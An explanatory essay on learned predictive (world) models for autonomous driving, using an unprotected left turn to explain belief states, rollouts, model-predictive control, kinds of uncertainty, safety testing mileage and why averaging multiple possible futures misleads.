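# Prediction under uncertainty for safe control, with autonomous driving as the test case

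## What does a predictive model do in a machine that drives?

A predictive model, or world model, is a learned function that predicts what may happen next from the present situation and a candidate action. It lets a machine compare actions before carrying any of them out. This matters most when one wrong action, such as pulling out in front of another car, can cause irreversible damage. Since before deep learning, control engineers have computed a machine's future from its equations of motion. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) cites an early learned version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Equations of motion describe the car itself quite well, but they leave out the people in other cars, whose behavior is a large part of the problem.

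Researchers disagree on how much the term "world model" should cover. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to predict how the future changes with the machine's own actions, so generating plausible video is not enough by itself. This narrower definition is the useful one for driving, because pulling out can change where an oncoming car goes, and the decision to pull out depends on predicting that change.

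### One left turn

A car is waiting to turn left at a crossroads in a country that drives on the right. Its light is green but has no arrow, so the turn is "unprotected", meaning that oncoming traffic has priority. A grey car is coming the other way, 45 metres off, at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). A van parked at the corner of the side street hides part of the pavement, where a pedestrian may be about to step onto the crossing.

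*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) gives an illustrative list of 21 things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and treats this turn as the most complex urban item that needs steering and speed control at the same time. *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Shu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difficulty to the unknown intentions of the oncoming drivers.

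The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where each road user is, how fast it is moving, what the traffic light shows, whether someone is standing behind the van, and what the driver of the grey car intends to do. The *observation* is the part of the state that the sensors detect. Cameras show the grey car's position and, over a few frames, its speed, but they can't show what is behind the van or what the driver intends. This gap between state and observation is called partial observability.

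A system can still estimate what it cannot see by keeping a probability distribution over the hidden facts, which engineers call a belief state, and updating it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 30% of drivers in the grey car's position yield, and that 80% of those who yield slow down early, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the grey car slows early, the probability that its driver is yielding rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. Shu and colleagues plan the left turn this way, treating it as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical form for choosing actions when part of the state is hidden.

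The *action* is what the machine can set. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (Henaff, Canziani and LeCun, 2019) uses two numbers: how hard the car accelerates or brakes, and how much it changes the steering angle. The *cost* is a number that grows as things get worse. In this paper, it is the sum of a term for closeness to other cars and a term for overlap with lane markings. At the left turn, those two terms alone would favour a car that never moves, so the designer must also add a term for waiting. How much weight to give that term is a judgement about safety that prediction cannot provide.

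The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the machine observes into an action. It can be a reflex learned from examples, with no explicit prediction.

### A rollout, step by step

Henaff and colleagues write the predictive model as

sₜ₊₁ = f(s₁:ₜ, aₜ, zₜ)

The next state is a function of the states so far, the current action, and a latent variable z, which stands for whatever the past and the action do not determine. The function takes several past states because a sequence of positions can show that a car is braking, which a single position cannot. Classical control theory has a similar equation with random noise in place of z. Here, different values of z can represent different behaviors, such as "the grey car keeps its speed" and "the grey car brakes".

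A rollout is a chain of such predictions. In this example, the turning car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and its path crosses the grey car's lane between the 6th and 10th metre of the turn. If the grey car brakes, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Time | Turning car: distance into the turn | Grey car's distance from the crossing point, if it keeps its speed | Grey car's distance, if it brakes |
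|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 m | 45 m | 45 m |
| 1 s | 1 m | 30 m | 32 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 15 m | 23 m |
| 3 s | 9 m | 0 m | 18 m |

For the same action, the two cars are in the same place after three seconds with the first value of z, while the turn succeeds with the other.

The model computes each row of the table from the row above it and uses no camera pictures after the start, so an error in one row carries into later rows and grows. If the grey car brakes at 2 metres per second squared but the model predicts 4, the predicted position is off by 1 metre after one second, 4 metres after two and 9 metres after three. Driving systems often use steps of a tenth of a second, so an eight-second prediction takes 80 steps.

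### Searching with the model, or training with it

A controller can use rollouts to search for its next action, a method called *model-predictive control*. It proposes several sequences of actions (go now, wait, creep forward two metres), runs each through the model, adds up the penalties along each predicted future, and picks the sequence with the lowest total. It carries out only the first action, then takes a new observation and searches again. Repeating the search makes the method tolerant of bad predictions. If the grey car starts to brake after half a second, the next search takes the braking into account. If the model predicts several possible futures, the controller must also decide how much weight to give each one, which the basic version of the method doesn't specify.

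The search can be very large. With only five levels of acceleration and five of steering, there are 25 possible commands at each step, which gives 15,625 sequences over three steps and about 10 to the power of 112 over eighty. That is too many to enumerate, so practical planners sample some sequences and improve the good ones, or use the slope of the cost to adjust a single sequence. Zhu explains that control theory gives a formula for the best action when the motion is linear and the cost quadratic, but an oncoming driver's motion is not linear. A controller that acts ten times a second also has only a tenth of a second for all of this. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) discusses using large generative models as the predictor inside such a loop, and names their computing time as a serious obstacle, along with their tendency to drift over long rollouts.

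A rollout also has to end at some point, and a car that is safe until then may crash a second later. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (Meta AI, 2022) outlines LeCun's proposed architecture, in which part of the cost is fixed by design and part comes from a trainable "critic" that estimates future cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the resulting cycle as close to model-predictive control, except that the machine has learned its model.

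The alternative is to train a policy inside the model beforehand. Henaff and colleagues start from a recorded traffic situation and let the policy network produce an action. They feed that action and a randomly drawn z to the predictive model, pass the predicted state back to the policy, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. They then compute how the total cost would change if each weight of the policy network changed slightly, and shift the weights in the direction that lowers the cost. The predictive model's weights stay frozen.

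This works because every part of the chain is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in the input changes the output. In the left turn, the car's position after three seconds is 2.5 times its acceleration in the first second, plus 1.5 times that in the second, plus 0.5 times that in the third. Reducing the acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared in the first second leaves the car 25 centimetres further back at the moment of danger, while the same reduction in the third second leaves it only 5 centimetres further back. So the gradient shows that the predicted collision is due mostly to the early decision to go, and no collision has to happen to reveal this. A trial-and-error learner with no model would have to learn it from outcomes.

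Zhu also describes a looser variant that uses the model as an ordinary simulator. The policy learns in this simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), and no gradient passes through the model.

The trained policy is fast because on the road it needs only one pass through a network and no search. But it relies on what it learned in training, whereas model-predictive control computes a plan for the current situation. Both inherit the model's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that a policy's performance becomes sensitive to the model's accuracy and bias. This applies just as much to search, because an optimiser selects plans that score well under the model, and a wrong prediction can make a bad plan score very well.

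### How big the future is

The table above follows two cars along two lines. A fuller description grows quickly.

| What the model outputs | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| One control command | 2 |
| Positions of 20 road users over 8 seconds, 10 steps a second (20 × 2 × 80) | 3,200 |
| One colour camera frame (1920 × 1080 × 3) | 6,220,800 |

Eight seconds of video from one camera, at ten frames a second, contains about 500 million numbers, which is why people in the field call it "high-dimensional". "Continuous" means that positions and speeds can take any value within a range, so the grey car can be 18 metres away, or 18.01.

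Dawid and LeCun compare this with text. A language model can give a probability to every word in its dictionary, because the dictionary is finite and the model predicts one word at a time. No such list exists for the next video frame. Even if each of the 3,200 position numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10 to the power of 3,200 combinations. Nearly all of them are absurd, such as cars jumping sideways or pedestrians moving at 200 km/h, and there are still far too many plausible ones to list. Dawid and LeCun conclude that such models may have to give up representing a full probability distribution over futures. A driving system may not need to go that far, since a model can still attach probabilities to a short list of candidate paths.

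Most of the six million numbers in a frame don't matter for driving. According to Meta AI's outline, a driver has to anticipate nearby cars but doesn't need to predict individual leaves on the trees. Separating relevant details from irrelevant ones automatically is hard, because a pedestrian half hidden by a van may occupy fewer pixels than the leaves.

### Two reasons for not knowing

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that remains however much training data the model has. For example, two drivers can approach the crossroads in ways that look identical on camera, and one yields while the other does not. A million more recorded approaches would improve the model's estimate of how often drivers yield, but it still could not predict with certainty whether a particular driver will.

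*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. Suppose a model trained only on recordings from dry summer streets has to predict how far a braking car will slide on snow. The distance follows a fairly regular pattern, but the training data contains no examples of it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. If a model receives only the grey car's position, the driver's choice looks random. If it also receives a view of the headlights, which the driver may flash to wave the other car through, the choice becomes more predictable. The richer input also takes more data to learn from, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

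Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from, so the common shorthand "the kind more data removes" also needs correcting. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example. A hidden fair coin fixes the outcome in situation B, but all training examples come from situation A, where the outcomes are unrelated coin flips. A billion examples of A leave exactly one bit of uncertainty about B, and a single observation of B removes it. On real roads, dry braking does carry some information about braking on snow, but another million dry kilometres may reduce a car's uncertainty in a blizzard very little, while one afternoon of driving in snow may reduce it a lot.

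The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses from the car at the crossroads. If another driver is undecided, the car can wait a moment or leave more room. But if there is snow on the road and the model's training data included none, the predicted stopping distances may be wrong, including the ones the car would use to work out how much room to leave.

### Where prediction sits in the system

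Many driving systems consist of modules. Perception finds the grey car and the van, prediction forecasts the grey car's path, planning selects a path for the self-driving car, and control turns that path into steering and pedal commands. Engineers can inspect and test each module separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weakness lies in the connections between modules: a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use effectively, and a perception module may score well on a detection measure that has little to do with driving.

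An end-to-end system learns the whole path from sensors to driving command or planned trajectory, with the final driving behaviour as the goal. Such a system may or may not make explicit predictions. The earliest networks mapped a road image straight to a steering command, with no explicit forecast. Guan and colleagues stress that most current systems are quite different. UniAD, which they treat as a turning point, still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but organises them all around the final plan. Other systems contain a world model and use imagined rollouts to compare candidate trajectories.

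### Open loop and closed loop

Researchers can score either kind of system in two ways. One is an *open-loop* test, in which they replay a recorded drive and measure how closely the model's output matches what the human driver did. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a widely used driving benchmark, notes that this takes few resources and needs no simulator, but never exposes the model to the consequences of its own actions. Suppose the human waited at the left turn and the model's output is "go". The test records an error of a few metres. The next frame still shows the car behind the line, where the human left it, so the model starts again from a safe position even though its own action would have moved the car out of it.

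In a *closed-loop* test the action takes effect. The car is now in the junction with the grey car bearing down on it, and the model has to cope with a situation of its own making. *Comfortably Stuck* calls this the more faithful measure of driving quality and adds that safety confines it to simulation. (A car on a public road is in closed loop as well, with real people in the other cars.)

The results of a closed-loop simulation depend on how the other vehicles are controlled. *DriveE2E* (2025), another benchmark, is only partly closed-loop. The simulator generates new sensor views for the car under test, but all other traffic follows recorded paths. This keeps the traffic realistic, but the other vehicles can't react to the test car. The recorded grey car will drive straight through a turning car that a real driver would have braked for. If an algorithm controls the grey car instead, it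 can brake, but the result then depends on whether it brakes the way people do.

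## Why is driving used to test learning without repeated failure?

Only a closed-loop test on public roads guarantees that the other drivers behave like people, but a mistake there can kill someone. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which in its basic form has to make mistakes in order to learn. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now at AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, has for years used driving as an example to argue that people must learn in some other way.

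### Cliffs and twenty hours

His argument has four steps:

1. A learner with no predictive model discovers that an action is bad only by taking it.
2. Some actions, such as steering off a road beside a cliff, are too costly to try even once.
3. People learn to drive in about 20 hours without crashing.
4. So they must know in advance what such an action would lead to.

LeCun's estimate of how long a person takes to learn to drive has changed a little. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, he says 15 hours, while a machine that uses current reinforcement learning must "drive off cliffs 10,000 times" before it learns not to. The outline of his ideas that Meta AI published in February 2022 gives about 20 hours. In the slides of a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) keeps that figure for "any 17 year-old" and adds that "unlimited Level-5" driving still does not exist (Level 5 is the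 industry's term for a car that drives itself everywhere with no human help). He repeated the comparison in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026.

LeCun explains the cliff example at more length in an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022). A driver knows from intuitive physics that turning the wheel to the right will send the car over the edge. A learner without a world model would have to "repeat falling off this cliff thousands of times" to find out that it's a bad idea, then thousands more to learn how to avoid it, and millions more to do so in every situation. The learner he has in mind is "tabular", meaning it keeps a separate record for each situation and carries nothing over from one bend to the next. Neural networks do carry experience over between similar bends, so thousands of falls is probably an exaggeration for them. But a network that starts with random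 weights hasn't yet learned to avoid its first cliff, and a car on a real road can't be allowed to fall even once.

A second argument in the same interview is about the amount of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives one number, and only occasionally. A label that puts a photograph in one of 1,000 categories carries just under 10 bits of information. A machine that predicts the next stretch of video can check its prediction against every pixel. Many of those pixels don't matter for driving, but the machine still gets some correction from every uneventful second on the road, unlike one that learns only from crashes.

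### How fair is the comparison?

A 17-year-old starts driving lessons with years of background knowledge. LeCun raises this objection himself in the interview and accepts it. He replies that this knowledge *is* the world model, and that babies acquire much of it by watching, before they can do much. His 2026 slides estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. At the same rate, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 68,000 hours, and 20 hours of driving practice add 0.03% to that. So we can infer little from the comparison about how efficiently people learn overall, but it does suggest how much a good general model helps with a new task. Meta AI gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, which a network trained on dry summer streets would not have learned.

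The 20-hour figure is harder to defend. In *Learning to Drive Safely* (2016), a review of research on young drivers, Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that most novices can steer, stop, keep to a lane and otherwise handle the vehicle reasonably well after about 6 hours. Learning to judge the speed and intentions of other cars while turning or merging takes longer, and nobody knows how much longer. The recommendation in the United States is 50 hours of supervised practice, and the Australian states of Queensland and Victoria require 100 and 120, but the review finds no empirical basis for any of these amounts.

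A learner also has a supervisor in the next seat who picks the roads and warns of hazards. Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out that this help can hide how weak the learner's more advanced skills are, so the supervisor is partly responsible for the learner not crashing. They also consider mistakes essential to learning, because mistakes provide feedback. So people do learn to drive by trial and error, but most of the errors are small, such as braking late or drifting towards the kerb.

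Crashes become more common once new drivers no longer have a supervisor. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (2025) reports that crash risk peaks immediately after licensing, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani find that drivers improve fastest in their first 1,000 miles and six months of driving alone. One study in the review *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents* found that teenagers' risk of a crash or near-crash in their first 18 months with a licence was almost four times that of adults. In a small survey of 267 American drivers aged 16 to 19, *Prevalence and Profiles of Risky Driving Behavior Among US Teenagers* (2024), 15.6% said they had been in at least one crash in the past year (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 21.8%).

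Some of this has causes other than failure to predict. More than half of the teenagers in that survey admitted to texting or emailing while driving. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers, who described growing skill but also changes in thrill-seeking and in how it felt to be a driver.

Twenty hours of practice can teach someone to control a car and avoid obvious catastrophes, but it does not make them a safe driver.

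That is still far more than trial and error from random weights would achieve in the same time, and nobody has to fall off a cliff thousands of times to learn it. It is less certain that a world model in LeCun's sense is the explanation, because a learner can also be told about cliffs or simply be afraid of them.

### What makes driving a good test, and an unusual one

Henaff and colleagues chose driving partly because a single poor action can have unacceptable consequences, which makes learning by failure unacceptable too. They also chose it because recordings of people driving are easy to collect and provide something else to learn from, though they bring problems of their own. Their data set contains 5,596 car trajectories from 45 minutes of traffic-camera footage. Chess also has plenty of recorded games, but a chess program can lose a million times without causing harm, so it has no need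 to learn without failing.

A self-driving car also has to predict people who react to it, such as another driver at a crossroads, whereas a robot arm in a cage mostly has to predict objects. Researchers can measure the car's success against human drivers, because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and the authorities count the deaths, injuries and crashes.

In other respects, driving is easier than many tasks where failure does serious harm. Engineers know the mechanics of a car well. Traffic rules make other people easier to predict; most drivers stop at a red light, for example. A car that can't handle a situation can also often stop. *Leveraging LiDAR-Based Simulations to Quantify the Complexity of the Static Environment* describes this as the fail-safe for Level 4 vehicles, which drive without supervision only under set conditions and park themselves when those conditions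 no longer hold. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and stopping may be the worst thing a car can do when it is halfway across the oncoming lane. A method that works on the road may therefore depend on a fallback that other machines lack.

### A car that did learn by trial and error

One experiment seems to contradict LeCun's argument. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to follow a lane in a real car, starting from random weights and without a predictive model. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, drove on 250 metres of private road. The network received the car's speed, its steering angle and the image from one forward-facing camera, and it set the steering and a target speed. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h or the safety driver took over.

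The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed until the episode ended, so the total grew with the distance the car covered before an intervention. One network, the "critic", learned to estimate how much reward would follow a given action in a given situation, and another, the "actor", learned to choose the actions that the critic rated highest. Training moved the critic's estimate towards the reward just received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the next moment. Since an intervention ends the reward, the critic first learns to give a low estimate to the moment just before an intervention, then to the moment before that, and so on. The car can thus learn to steer away from the edge of the lane well before the driver would step in.

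Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the car's commands during training so that it would try new actions. More noise exposed the car to more situations but made its behavior harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so they had to balance variety against predictability.

The best run from raw images took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and in testing the car covered 143 metres per intervention. With a second network that compressed each image to a short list of numbers, the car needed only 11 episodes and 15 minutes, and then drove the route with no intervention. Those 11 episodes totalled 195.5 metres, less than the length of the road. A car driving straight ahead at constant speed covered about 23 metres per intervention, so the road required steering.

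This refutes the claim that trial and error always needs thousands of disasters. There were a handful of failures, and in each one the safety driver took the wheel. But the safety driver did the predicting, and had to see that the car was about to leave the lane and act before it did. The car was moving at less than 3 metres a second. At 100 km/h, the driver would have a tenth of the time.

The task was also very narrow, with no junctions or traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team ended the episode and erased it from the training. The team had first tuned the learning settings in a simulator, where failures did no harm. Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that the reward might teach a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic (a right turn in Britain, a left turn in America). They also expect the training signal to weaken as the car improves,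 because interventions become rarer.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

The same rarity makes it hard to show that a finished car is safe. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how hard it is. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is

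(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the car's fatality rate is below the benchmark, the tester needs enough miles without a death that a car exactly at the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. That requires Fn to be at least ln 20, or about 3, so n must be at least about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give this as 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

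Even a clean record of that length shows only that the car is no worse than the average human driver. To show that it is better takes many more miles:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

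The second row assumes that the car is 20% better and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting it. For comparison, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015, with no deaths. At the human rate, that distance would lead to 0.014 deaths on average, so the lack of deaths is almost no evidence of how safe the cars were.

The human benchmark is uncertain and changes over time. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, and the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. If engineers replace the car's software halfway through the 275 million miles, the first half doesn't count as evidence about the new software unless they can show that the change made no difference to safety.

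The time needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet. With 2,500 cars instead of 100, driving the 275 million miles takes six months. Driverless fleets in service do build up crash records, but by then the cars are carrying passengers. By this calculation, test-driving can't prove a low death rate before release, though it could provide evidence on injuries and minor crashes much earlier. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other methods, including simulation, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

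### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from. Engineers often refer to the "long tail" of driving, meaning the many unusual situations that each occur rarely. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the difficulty comes from two properties of dangerous events, rather than from the shape of the distribution. These events are rare, and they can differ in a huge number of ways (weather, road layout, what other people do), so most data contains very little information about them. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity.

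A training program estimates the gradient, the direction in which to shift a network's weights, from a batch of examples. Suppose one moment of driving in a million is dangerous, and the network can learn to avoid crashes only from those moments. A batch of 1,000 moments then has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one dangerous moment. The other moments' contributions to the gradient cancel out on average, but not exactly in any one batch, so they add noise to the estimate.

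Liu and Feng compare this ordinary estimate with one that sets the contribution of every harmless moment to zero. Both estimates have the same average, but if a fraction p of moments is dangerous, the ordinary one has at least 1/p times the variance, or a million times here. The variance of an average shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, so the ordinary method needs at least a million times as much data to be equally precise. The proof assumes that harmless moments contribute nothing on average and that their individual gradients are about as large as those of dangerous moments. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, and they expect the second to hold roughly at the start of training.

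A safer car makes the problem worse, because it gets into fewer dangerous situations to learn from. Kendall and colleagues' car would have had this problem on a longer road.

Liu and Feng suggest ways to reduce the difficulty. Developers can concentrate training on dangerous events, for instance by flagging moments when the human driver acted differently from how the software would have. This removes the noise from the harmless moments, but developers still have to record or generate the dangerous ones. Engineers can also make such events less frequent through more defensive driving or sensors in the road infrastructure. At the left turn, a sensor on the far corner might detect the pedestrian behind the van, but combining its data with the car's own takes time that the car may not have.

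The remaining option is a system that generalises better from what it has already seen. Liu and Feng use LeCun's comparison with a different number: people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, so a machine might also learn without vast amounts of driving data. A predictive model helps with part of this, because it can learn how cars brake and steer from ordinary driving, without any failure. But Liu and Feng count predicting other road users among the tasks affected by the curse of rarity. If a pedestrian steps out in the middle of the block, a small error in the predicted path can make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake, and millions of miles of ordinary traffic may contain very few such cases.

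## Why can a traffic scene not be predicted as a single future?

Better data on rare events would remove some prediction errors, but a traffic scene would still have several possible futures because more data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. If a model can output only one prediction, the most common training method pushes that prediction towards the average of the possible futures, which may be a future that never happens.

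### The average of two safe paths

A cyclist is riding towards a pile of sand in the road and is equally likely to pass 2 metres to its left or 2 metres to its right. A model trained to predict the cyclist's sideways position is penalised by the square of the distance between its prediction and the outcome.

If the model predicts the left-hand path, its squared-error penalty is 0 half the time and 4² = 16 the other half, an average of 8. Predicting the right-hand path gives the same average. Predicting the middle gives a penalty of 2² = 4 every time, so training pushes the prediction towards a path straight through the sand, where the cyclist won't go.

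The same holds for any set of outcomes. Let Y be the outcome, μ its mean given everything the model has observed, and c the prediction. Writing Y − c as (Y − μ) + (μ − c), squaring it and taking the average gives

E[(Y − c)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2(μ − c)·E[Y − μ] + (μ − c)²

The middle term is zero because Y differs from its own mean by zero on average. E[(Y − μ)²] is the variance of Y, so only (μ − c)² depends on the prediction, and it is smallest when c = μ. A path consists of many numbers, but squared error adds up over them, so the best prediction for each number is its own mean. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the best prediction for each situation separately. A less flexible network also averages over situations that are similar but not identical.

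The problem remains when one outcome is more likely than the other. If 70% of cyclists pass on the left, the best prediction is 0.8 metres left of centre, which is still in the sand if the pile is 2 metres wide. At the left turn, the oncoming grey car will be at the crossing point after three seconds if it keeps its speed, and 18 metres short of it if it brakes. If the chance of braking is 30%, its average predicted position is 5.4 metres short, so the forecast shows a near miss even though the chance of a collision is 70%.

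Penalising absolute distance instead of squared distance helps a little, because it makes the median the best prediction. For the evenly split cyclist, every position between the two paths then has the same average error, so training no longer favours the middle but can still produce it. With a 70/30 split, the median is the left-hand path, which a cyclist might take, but the forecast omits the path taken by the other 30%. The solution is to let the model predict several paths, which the next section describes.

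### The same effect in pictures

When the model predicts camera frames, the averaging blurs them. Suppose the cyclist is dark, with a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road is pale, at 160. A pixel on the left-hand path will be 40 or 160 with equal chance, so the best prediction under squared error is 100. The same goes for a pixel on the right-hand path. The predicted picture contains two half-transparent cyclists, one on each side of the sand. If the cyclist could be in dozens of positions, the predicted picture would show a smear.

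Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) made this argument for pixels in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* and measured the effect on sports videos. Their networks received four frames and predicted the next one. They scored the predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, using only the parts of the picture that moved. This measure is logarithmic, with higher scores being better and 10 points corresponding to a tenfold difference in squared error. The network trained with squared error scored 27.6, slightly worse than repeating the last frame, which scored 28.6. The same network trained with absolute error scored 28.7.

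Pixel-by-pixel accuracy scores can also hide the problem. In *Anti-aliasing Predictive Coding Network for Future Video Frame Prediction* (2023), a model's predicted images became increasingly blurred while its score stayed high. This matters for driving because a blurred pedestrian takes up few pixels and adds little to the total error. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) still listed this averaging as an open issue five years after Mathieu and colleagues' paper.

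Averaging does no harm when the output is a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether someone will be in a given square metre of road. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the mean is the probability of yes. A map of these probabilities would correctly show 50% on each side of the sand. But it wouldn't show that the same cyclist can't be on both sides at once, because each square has its own number.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

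Some of the uncertainty is about choices that people haven't made yet. If the cyclist decides only at the last moment which side to take, there is no decision for a sensor to detect beforehand. But if a driver has already decided to turn off at the next street, a sensor may detect signs of that intention in how the car slows or drifts towards the kerb.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation under uncertainty*, represent a road user's intention as a hidden variable with ten possible values, which the model infers from movement. The value can change at every step, depending on the road user's position. The researchers compared forecasts based on one second of past movement with forecasts based on five, expecting the longer history to help because the road user would already have carried out part of the intention. On the road, however, waiting for those four extra seconds of movement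 uses up time in which the car could have reacted.

A person hidden behind a van gives no visible clues about where they will go. Developers can train a model to guess at hidden road users from how visible ones behave. For example, if the car ahead brakes for no apparent reason, someone may be crossing. But according to *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), these methods still have great difficulty predicting the exact paths of people in blind zones.

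Sensor noise affects measurements even of objects the self-driving car can see clearly. If it misjudges the grey car's speed by half a metre per second, the predicted position is off by 1.5 metres after three seconds. More measurements usually reduce this kind of error, but they can't show what a driver will do before the driver has decided.

### When the forecast depends on the plan

The remaining source of uncertainty is how other people react to the car. The conceptual paper *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the unprotected left turn as an example. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how other people respond, what the car can see, and how much room it has left to recover from a mistake. So there is no single future for the car to forecast before it chooses what to do.

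A forecast that leaves out the turning car's plan can mislead. Suppose that in recordings of this junction, the turning car waited in 75% of encounters, and in 15% of those the oncoming driver slowed down anyway. In the other 25% of encounters the turning car pulled out, and the oncoming driver slowed down in 75% of those. The forecast mixes the two groups and puts the chance that the oncoming driver slows down at 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 30%. That matches the recordings overall, but it is twice the correct figure if the turning car is going to wait and less than half the correct figure if it is going to pull out.

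Giving the model the plan as an input, as Henaff and colleagues do with the action in their equation, may not solve this problem. The model would predict that 75% of oncoming drivers brake when the machine pulls out, which may be too optimistic. Human drivers probably pulled out when the other car was far away or its driver had flashed the headlights. If the machine pulls out when those drivers would have waited, fewer than 75% of oncoming drivers may brake. A recording contains only the response to the action that someone took. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that giving a model actions as input is not enough to support claims about what an untried action would cause. Such claims need explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by controlled experiments or interactive simulation.

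The reactions can also spread beyond the nearest car. Ma and colleagues give the example of a slightly pushy merge that causes no collision but sets off a wave of braking further back. Repeated waiting can also end in deadlock or provoke other drivers into behaving less predictably.

### Eight road users, 6,561 futures

Other road users also react to one another, so forecasting each one separately is not enough. If eight road users can each do one of three things, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If each can choose again a few seconds later, there are about 43 million.

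Most of these combinations can be impossible. Eight cars driving close together in one lane at the same speed might each speed up, keep that speed or slow down. Over a long enough forecast, any car that is faster than the one in front will hit it. Only 45 of the 6,561 combinations, or 0.7%, avoid a collision. Cars at a junction have more freedom than cars in a queue, but two of them still can't occupy the same spot at the same time.

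Separate forecasts for each road user omit how their actions depend on each other, even when each forecast is correct. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and each goes first half the time. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, although exactly one of them always goes first. Wei and colleagues treat road users independently for simplicity and suggest adding interactions between them.

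A planner can't simulate every combination of what road users might do, and Ma and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to. Many combinations differ only in what someone does far behind the car, so they require the same action. It is hard to discard these redundant combinations without also discarding one in which somebody steps into the road.

### How small errors grow

A simple bound shows how fast errors can build up along a rollout. Let eₜ be the error after t steps and ε the largest new error the model adds in a single step. Let L be the factor by which an existing difference can grow from one step to the next. Then

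eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε

and after T steps from a perfect starting point the error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹). The result depends heavily on L. Here it is for an eight-second rollout of 80 steps, with a new error of 1 centimetre per step:

| Growth factor L | Largest possible error after 8 seconds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 cm |
| 1 | 80 cm |
| 1.05 | 9.7 m |

These are worst cases, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. L is below 1 when people correct deviations, for example by steering back to the middle of their lane. It can be far above 1 when a small difference changes a decision. If two cars approach a narrow gap at almost the same moment, an error of 20 centimetres in one car's position can reverse the prediction of which goes first, and the rest of the forecast then follows from the wrong order.

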